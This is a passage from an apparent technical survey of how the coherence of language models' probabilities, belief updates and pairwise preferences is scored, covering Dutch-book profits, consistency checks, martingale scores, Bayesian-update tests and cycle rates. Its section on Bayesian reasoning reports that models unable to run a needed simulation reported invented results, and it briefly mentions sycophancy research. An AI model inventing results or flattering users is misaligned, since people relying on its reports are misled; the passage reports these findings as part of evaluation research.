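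Kato uses a cap on each stake to show that a model is miscalibrated without knowing any outcomes. Calibrated answers can still allow an ordinary Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always predicts rain correctly, with 0% or 100%, but gives dry weather 50% every day. Both sets of answers are calibrated, yet a bettor can profit every day by buying tickets on both rain and dry weather when the probabilities sum to 50% and selling both when they sum to 150%. Kato therefore requires the bettor to place the same stake on a question whenever the forecaster gives it the same answer. The bettor then can't buy the 50% ticket on some days and sell it on others, and the average guaranteed profit falls to zero. If some profit remains under this restriction, the forecaster must be miscalibrated. Kato tested four prediction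 systems on two data sets. One of the eight combinations failed a preliminary test. For the other seven, the lower bounds on calibration error, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

### Dutch books against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar computed the total-stake score for 15 models. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it to estimate the probabilities of the 14 events for the next day. They used a fresh session for each event.

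Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released shortly before the test period, so it could not have memorised the returns. Early trials also suggested it was unusually coherent. The mean profit from betting against its probabilities was 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

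GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of newer commercial ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199, so its worst answer on each stock-day was wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their mean profits differed by a factor of about 100. Part of this contrast comes from the scales. A coherent model has a profit of zero, but no model can get close to a Brier score of zero because next-day returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who knew only that returns roughly follow a bell curve would score about 0.20 on these 14 events, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

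A fairer comparison is how reliably each measure separates the models. Among the 105 pairs of models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101 pairs, compared with 32 for the difference in Brier score. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but a correlation across 15 models doesn't show that reducing a model's losses would improve its forecasts. The training data for some of the other models may have included the returns, which would have improved their Brier scores.

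Incoherence increased when questions connected two stocks or several days. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B answered the 14 questions about each of two stocks, plus 16 about joint events, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Adding the joint events raised the mean profit from betting against the model by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

Some increase was to be expected because there were more events to bet on, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events. For example, the probability that stock A falls sharply should equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In the dispersed sets, the joint events involved different ranges of stock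 A and didn't add up to any single-stock event. The mean profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison for one stock over two days found a difference of 0.002.

**Changes to the query.** The researchers then kept the 14 next-day events fixed and changed how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about them:

| Change | Effect on mean profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Fell nearly to zero |
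| An event and its opposite in one query | Fell |
| Two loosely related events in one query | Rose |
| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Telling the model to count those frequencies and start from them | Rose sharply |
| Naming the company | Rose |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Rose sharply |
| Adding an irrelevant remark | Usually rose, by up to about ten times |
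| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Fell slightly |

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This gut feeling was added to all 14 questions, including those about opposite events, so a model that moved towards 70% each time would overstate the probability of both an event and its opposite. Optimism might conceivably be evidence about the stock, but the model's answers should still be consistent with each other.

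When all 14 events were in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities left about as little profit as rounding would produce. This suggests that the model can give coherent probabilities when it sees related questions together. The result resembles GPT-5's near-perfect sums on the election questionnaire, where earlier answers stayed visible. This coherence offers little protection to people who ask related questions in separate conversations.

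Averaging several answers to the same question may cancel out some of their errors, and it can never raise the score above the average of their separate scores. Here it helped only slightly because GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer on all five attempts to 95% of the questions, so there was little randomness to remove.

The researchers also asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure. But these questions were also more complicated, because the model had to assume the stock would still be listed.

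All of these results concern stock returns. Only GPT-OSS-120B was tested with different queries, so a different prompt might change the ranking of the 15 models.

### Choosing the events

Adding events to a test can't lower the score, because the bettor can always stake nothing on them. A low score may therefore just mean that the evaluator asked about too few events.

Suppose a model gives 0.4 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Any two of these answers are compatible, since they sum to 0.8 and leave 0.2 for the third outcome, so a bettor limited to two of the outcomes can't make a sure profit. A bettor who bets on all three can make a sure profit of 0.2/3, or about 0.067, per unit staked. Dragonevskiy uses this idea to define a series of scores. Each score allows the bettor to combine more statements than the previous one, and is at least as high.

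Different versions of the same question can also count as separate events, because a statement should have the same probability however the evaluator asks about it. Dragonevskiy tested small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were nearly coherent within a single question format. When the bettor could also bet across formats and on negated statements, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit staked.

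An answer can raise the score even if it seems to play no part in a conflict. In a case adapted from De Bona and Finger, a model gives "rain with wind" a probability of 0.52 and "rain without wind" 0.50. These sum to 1.02, and spreading the gap of 0.02 above 1 over two answers gives a total-stake score of 0.01. The model then gives "rain" a probability of 0.80. This is compatible with either of the first two answers alone, so the only minimal inconsistent subset is still the first pair. But the first two answers should now sum to exactly 0.80, rather than to at most 1. The gap grows to 0.22, and spreading it over three answers gives a score of 0.073.

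De Bona and Finger use their example to prove that no score for probabilities can have three attractive properties at once: being zero only for consistent answers, changing smoothly as the answers change, and ignoring answers that aren't part of any minimal inconsistent subset. The total-stake score has the first two.

Comparing scores from different event sets can therefore mislead. Li and colleagues measured the average errors in the sums of Jev's probabilities. With a cap on the total stake, these errors become scores of 0.064/2 = 0.032 for a label and its negation and 0.141/3 = 0.047 for three mutually exclusive labels. Another model that scored 0.040 on the three labels would be more coherent than Jev on that test, but would seem less coherent if its score were compared with Jev's 0.032 on negations.

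Adding unrelated questions can also make the score misleading. When Andrews and Sarkar combined the answers about two stocks without any joint events, the score for each date was the larger of the two stocks' scores, so the average over all dates went up even though no answer had changed.

An evaluator can't solve the problem by including every event, because the linear program needs a constraint for each finest outcome, and the number of outcomes can grow quickly. Four ranges over four days give 256 outcomes, and 30 logically unrelated yes-or-no claims give more than a billion. Checking coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. De Bona and Finger note that specialised programs can still handle thousands of probabilities by using only the outcomes they need. Dragonevskiy limits how many statements the bettor may combine, which keeps the calculation manageable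 but gives only a lower bound on the full score.

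## Scoring related forecasts and changes of belief

Listing every possible outcome is practical for one stock's next-day return but not for elections, wars and product launches. For events like these, evaluators usually check forecasts on small groups of related questions for consistency. They can also compare one forecast at different times, because probability theory constrains how a forecast may change as evidence arrives.

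### Early checks on chess and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested their method on chess engines as well as language models. Besides rotating boards, they took 400,000 positions in which the player to move had only one legal move. Playing that move can't change who is winning, but Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases. In another 400,000 positions, they played the move Leela recommended, and the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the recommended move cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

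Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the discrepancy larger found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

They applied four checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two of which tested the negation and paraphrase norms. For the monotonicity check, they asked the models to forecast quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028 and later years. For the Bayes' rule check, they tested whether the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, equalled the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. The two products must be equal because each is the probability that A and B both happen.

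The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The scores for negation and Bayes' rule use different scales, so the models' poor scores on Bayes' rule don't necessarily mean it is where they reason worst. The negation score is the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and one. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 gives a score of 0.2.

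Reducing one kind of violation didn't reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and Bayes' rule violations did not improve.

### Ten checks on related questions

Paleka and colleagues extended this work to ten checks and put all of them on a common scale. In the table, p(A) is the model's probability for A:

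| Check | Questions | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, which follows from A | p(A) is at most p(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 |
| Or | A; B; A or B | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most their sum |
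| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) |
| But | A; B without A; A or B | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B without A) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The first three multiply to give the fourth |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | p(A) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by p(B) and p(not B) |

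To compare consistency with accuracy, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. A language model wrote another 2,621 from news articles, of which they used 1,000. Because news articles mostly report things that happened, nearly every answer would have been "yes", so the model also wrote variants with a different place or organisation. A second model with internet access supplied the answers, with an error rate below 5%. All the events happened between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

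For checks that combine two questions, a model rated up to 2,000 pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 it rated highest. They gave most forecasters 500 groups of questions for each check and asked every question separately.

### The arbitrage metric

The first of Paleka and colleagues' two metrics is again a guaranteed profit, which they keep finite by letting prices move instead of capping the stakes. They imagine a market maker who quotes the model's probabilities as prices and changes a price when someone trades. If a trader moves an answer's probability from x to y and that answer turns out to be true, the trader earns log y − log x dollars, which is a loss if y is lower than x.

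Suppose the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b. The calculation has four steps:

1. The trader moves the prices to a coherent pair, p for the event and 1 − p for its opposite.
2. If the event happens, the trader earns log p − log a on the question about the event. The true answer to the opposite question is "no", and its probability has moved from 1 − b to p, which earns log p − log(1 − b).
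3. If the event doesn't happen, the same reasoning gives log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) on one question and log(1 − p) − log b on the other.
4. Raising p increases the total in step 2 and reduces the total in step 3, so the smaller total is as large as possible when the two are equal.

Setting them equal gives

p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)]

In log-odds, p is halfway between a and 1 − b, which are the probabilities that the model gave the event directly and by way of its opposite. Putting this p back into either total gives the score:

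guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

In the earlier election example, where both answers are 60%, the trader moves both prices to 50%. Each square root is √0.24, or 0.490, so their sum is 0.980. Since −2 log 0.980 is about 0.041, the trader makes about four cents whoever wins. Answers of 99% and 21% also add up to 120%, but they earn the trader 14 cents because the metric, like log-odds, gives more weight to errors near certainty. Answers of 50% and 60%, which are at the failure threshold, earn the trader about one cent.

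The paraphrase check uses the same formula, with the second wording's probability in place of 1 − b. Most of the other checks have no simple formula, so a program finds the best prices numerically.

### The frequentist metric

The second metric, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. It tests whether a model's violation is larger than would be likely from a hypothetical forecaster who runs a perfectly coherent simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often an event occurred. The forecaster runs a new set of simulations for each question, so the answers for an event and its opposite rarely sum to exactly one.

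If the true probability is t, the standard deviation of the forecaster's estimate is √(t(1 − t)/400). The researchers don't know t, so they use the model's own answers instead. For negation, the metric is

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. Because √400 is 20, the gap is 20v standard deviations wide. The researchers tolerate 2.58 standard deviations, so the limit is 2.58/20, or 0.129, and the imaginary forecaster would exceed it on only about 1% of negation pairs. Answers of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass. Answers of 60% and 60% score 0.289, almost six standard deviations.

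The number 400 sets how strict the test is. It is not an estimate of any real model's noise, which an evaluator has to measure by repeating and rewording the questions.

### Which checks tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, most both with and without an instruction to reason first. All were inconsistent, including the reasoning models. On the market questions, o1-mini failed 61% of negation pairs by the frequentist metric, while the imaginary forecaster would be expected to fail 1%.

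The table gives the correlation between each check's average violation and the forecasters' Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini failed each check on the market questions, as measured by the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Market questions, arbitrage | Market questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist | o1-mini failures |
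|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 27% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | 48% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 65% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 41% |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 30% |
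| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 47% |
| All checks | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy on both sets of questions and by both metrics. The "or" and "and-or" checks barely predicted it. Negation, the most familiar check, predicted accuracy on the market questions but had a slight correlation in the wrong direction on the news questions. The checks that o1-mini failed most often were not the ones that best predicted accuracy.

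These correlations rest on few data points. The researchers plotted 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions, and several were the same model with different instructions. Even if the forecasters were independent, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.53 for the market questions and 0.58 for the news questions to be statistically significant. The correlations may also arise because better models are better at both tasks. For comparison, the researchers correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

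Accuracy scores have problems too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns about leaked outcomes. A model whose training data ends later also has an advantage unrelated to its judgement.

Training a model on outcomes can make its forecasts more consistent on some checks and less consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a small Qwen model before and after training it to forecast. Average arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

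### Adjusting forecasts to remove violations

The trader's best prices are a coherent set of forecasts, so an evaluator could replace the model's answers with them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this. It takes a question, generates a related one, asks the model both, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question.

This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the forecaster adjusts each question using a different partner. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The forecaster adjusts the first answer to about 55% and the second to about 65%, so they still disagree. Repeating the adjustment brings them closer but multiplies the number of queries. Using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so the researchers tried only a few combinations, with GPT-4o-mini.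 These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

| Check used for adjustment | Negation violation | Paraphrase violation | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

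Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations but more than doubled violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Adjusting for paraphrase or expected evidence made them slightly more accurate. The researchers concluded that the method does not reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

A guaranteed profit means that the total score on all the related questions improves, but the forecast for the one question the user asked can still get worse. Suppose a model gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 50% chance, and the adjusted forecasts are 75% and 25%. If it rains, the forecast for dry weather has improved by more than the forecast for rain has worsened, so the total score is better. But a user who asked only about rain would have been better off with the original 90%.

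A newer system tries to identify which of the conflicting forecasts is better supported. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) started with GPT-5.1 forecasts based on web searches. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events that each imply the next. GPT-5.1's forecasts were still far from coherent. The probabilities for opposites, and for each set of alternatives, should sum to 100%. The mean squared errors of these sums were 0.047 for opposites and 0.224 for sets of alternatives, which correspond to misses of about 22 and 47 percentage points.

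The researchers compared several ways of repairing the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum-to-one norms |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a small model to reconcile them using GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

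The trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7% when it saw the forecasts without the reasoning behind them, so most of its advantage came from the reasoning. Its training also rewarded accuracy on past questions, so the gain doesn't show that consistency alone makes forecasts better. The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than averaging ten runs.

### Bayes' rule and the martingale property

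The norms so far relate answers to different questions at one time. Bayes' rule relates the probability of a hypothesis H before and after some evidence E:

p(H given E) = p(E given H) × p(H) / p(E)

Suppose a model gives a bill a 40% chance of becoming law. A committee votes on it tomorrow. The model assigns a 90% probability to committee approval if the bill will become law and 30% if it won't. The overall chance of approval is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54%. If the committee approves the bill, the probability that it becomes law should rise to 0.36/0.54, or 67%. If the committee rejects it, the probability should fall to 0.04/0.46, or 9%.

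The rule is simpler in log-odds. The change in the log-odds of H equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, p(E given H) divided by p(E given not H). Committee approval is three times as likely if the bill will become law as if it won't, so approval multiplies the odds of the bill becoming law by three, from 2:3 to 2:1.

Whether the forecast rises or falls depends on the vote, whose outcome is unknown today. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, tomorrow's forecast averages 0.54 × 67% + 0.46 × 9% = 40%, the same as today's. The martingale property is that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The expected evidence check tests this property for a single yes-or-no piece of evidence.

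### Scoring predictable drift

The martingale property lets an evaluator test changes of belief without knowing the right answer or how strong the evidence was. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to look for entrenchment, the tendency of a model to reason its way further towards what it already thought. Another model, GPT-4o, read each reasoning step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line across many questions:

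change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, because the earlier belief shouldn't predict the change. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains on average five percentage points relative to one that starts at 30%. A negative score means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They also varied the instructions. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum debates. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072,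 compared with 0.075 without special instructions. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates a belief too high by chance, its next rating will probably be lower, so such errors push the slope below zero.

A positive score doesn't always mean that reasoning did harm, though. Suppose a model's first guess is right 80% of the time, but it gives that guess a probability of only 60%. After some reasoning, it raises the probability to 80%. Its beliefs move predictably further toward the answer it already favored, which gives a score of 2, yet its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 because its first probability was too low. He et al. found that scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores on forecasts, which suggests that the drift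 they measured there was mostly harmful. They did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the slope and a test of how much beliefs move to agents planning experiments. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in a probability equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. In the example of the bill, both are 0.083. More movement than the fall in uncertainty suggests over-reaction, and less suggests entrenchment.

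According to the paper, a rational agent can score as over-reacting on both measures. This can happen when the agent starts out overconfident. Suppose it gives 90% to some events and 10% to others, when half of the events in each group happen, and then sees conclusive evidence. Its high beliefs fall on average and its low ones rise, so the slope is negative even though the agent expected no drift and every update follows Bayes' rule. With real evidence, these tests therefore measure the calibration of the starting beliefs as well as the quality of the updates.

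The property also applies without outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it over a sequence of answers that the model itself generates. As the model conditions on its own earlier answers, its beliefs shouldn't shift systematically.

### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

An evaluator who also elicits how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis can calculate what the update should have been. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. In one example, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability of each name before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each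 name.

For each pair of hypotheses, the expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in log-odds. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these updates over 6,460 cases. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A correlation measures whether observed updates are proportional to expected ones, but not whether they are large enough. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also reported the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. For the models in the main comparison, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so the models' beliefs moved less than half as far as their own probabilities implied. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the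 evidence sentences were much less probable as text than the names.

The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement with Fluri and colleagues, who saw little improvement on Bayes' rule from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. Their score measured the size of errors, so it can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. Imran and colleagues tested only models with at most 15 billion parameters and no chatbot training.

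*BASIL* (2025) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by comparing a model's stated beliefs in conversation with those that Bayes' rule gives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games in which a model has to work out its opponent's strategy. The updates became less Bayesian as the games went on. In early rounds, updates to the model's internal beliefs were more Bayesian than updates to its stated beliefs.

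Reasoning and tools make a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The researchers specified every probability, so they could calculate the correct belief after each result. They also used a game of twenty questions about animals, calculating the Bayesian answer from the model's own probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended both tasks with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an ideal Bayesian player. With reasoning, recent models calculated the protein probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent through ten questions about animals.

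In a harder protein world, no exact formula gives the correct belief, so finding it requires a simulation. Models identified the need for one but could not run it, so they reported invented results or used crude approximations. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the Bayesian answer.

### Training models to update

Models can also learn to update their beliefs by imitating an ideal Bayesian. Qiu and colleagues trained models on a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user gives fixed but hidden weights to price, duration, departure time and number of stops. One version learned from the user's true choices, and another learned from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the choices so far.

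Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) replicated the result with Gemma-2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Training on the recommendations worked better, even though they are sometimes wrong and the true choices never are, because the recommendations always follow from what the assistant has seen. In the early rounds, nobody could infer the true choice from that evidence.

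The model trained on the Bayesian also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to the Bayesian's last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter here, and shuffling the earlier rounds didn't significantly change either trained model's agreement with the Bayesian.

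Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues found the benefits carried over to new tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach by training Llama-3.1-8B on a Bayesian teacher's choice of questions as well as its beliefs. Both methods need training tasks simple enough for a program to calculate or approximate the Bayesian answer, which rules out most of the world events forecasters care about.

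## Scoring whether preferences fit one ranking

To test a model's preferences, an evaluator usually shows it two options at a time and asks which one it prefers. The main norm is transitivity, which requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. If a model chooses one option from every pair and its choices are transitive, they fit a single ranking from best to worst.

### Cycle rates

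The simplest preference score is the share of option triples that form a cycle. Suppose a model compares three summaries of an article and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits these choices, because whichever summary comes first, the model prefers another one to it. The score is

cycle rate = cyclic triples / all triples

The three pairwise comparisons among three options have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles. A model that chose at random would therefore have a cycle rate of 25% on average.

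Evaluators can count cycles from the number of comparisons each option wins, without inspecting every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option that wins w comparisons beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding this up over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle. Suppose four options win 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The options with two wins each beat both others in one triple, and the options with one win never do, so two of the four triples have no cycle and the other two are cycles.

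Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied this score to models that judge other models' writing as a cheap substitute for human graders. Four judges compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, average cycle rates ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, but between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle adds only 1.8 percentage points to a document's rate. On its worst document, Mistral Small formed cycles in 17 of the 56 triples, more than random choice would produce on average. The low average rates are reassuring when ranking the systems over many documents, but the ranking of a single document's summaries may still be unreliable.

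Other tests of judges use different denominators. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had models compare long answers to questions and report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They treat a triple as untestable if the judge's first two choices already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. Leaving out such triples raises a random judge's cycle rate from 25% to 50%. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports the share of samples that contain any cycle, which reached 6.7% among leading judges.

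Ties also affect the score. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six smaller models to compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The rate of full cycles was then 0.0% for every model. However, in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, a model tied A with B and B with C but did not tie A with C. This need not be an error, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, as when someone adds sugar to tea one gram at a time. If an evaluator doesn't allow ties, the choice between near-equals becomes close to random, and random choices can produce cycles.

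Brocai and Becker's argument for tolerating such errors uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and sets

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

If two options' strengths differ by 0.1, the judge should prefer the stronger one about 52% of the time, so a reversed verdict is unsurprising and barely changes the fitted ranking. If they differ by 4, the judge should prefer the stronger one 98% of the time, so a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the judge's agreement with human rankings correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs but only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs.

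Removing cycles does not reliably improve a ranking. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest comparisons needed to make each judge's choices transitive. Compared with counting wins, this raised agreement with human rankings for one judge, lowered it for another and left it unchanged for the other two.

### Fitting a utility function

A cycle rate is based on comparisons among three options at a time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one utility function could explain a model's choices among hundreds of outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order.

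Because a model may choose the same outcome in only 16 of 20 trials, the researchers fitted a random utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ. The model prefers x to y when its draw for x is higher, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator is about 0.71, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(1.41), or 92%.

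The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked the model to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of these pairs, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close, and used the answers to estimate a mean and variance for each outcome's utility. They measured coherence mainly by how often these estimates predicted the model's usual choice on pairs left out of the fit. They also looked for a low cycle rate and for decisiveness, which they took as a sign that the model has preferences about most pairs.

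GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for simulated random choices. Across models, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and cycle rates fell below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, but the newest models they tested date from 2024.

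Some of this coherence depends on how the researchers treated order effects. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it chose whichever option was labeled A. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers therefore interpreted "always A" as indifference and averaged the two orders to get 50%. This made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models, which supports their interpretation. But it also turns apparent contradictions into ties, and a user who asks only once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

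### What a good fit leaves open

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise an objection familiar from philosophy, that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. Some utility function always fits choices that contain no cycles, and even random choices may contain none if each option appears in only a few comparisons.

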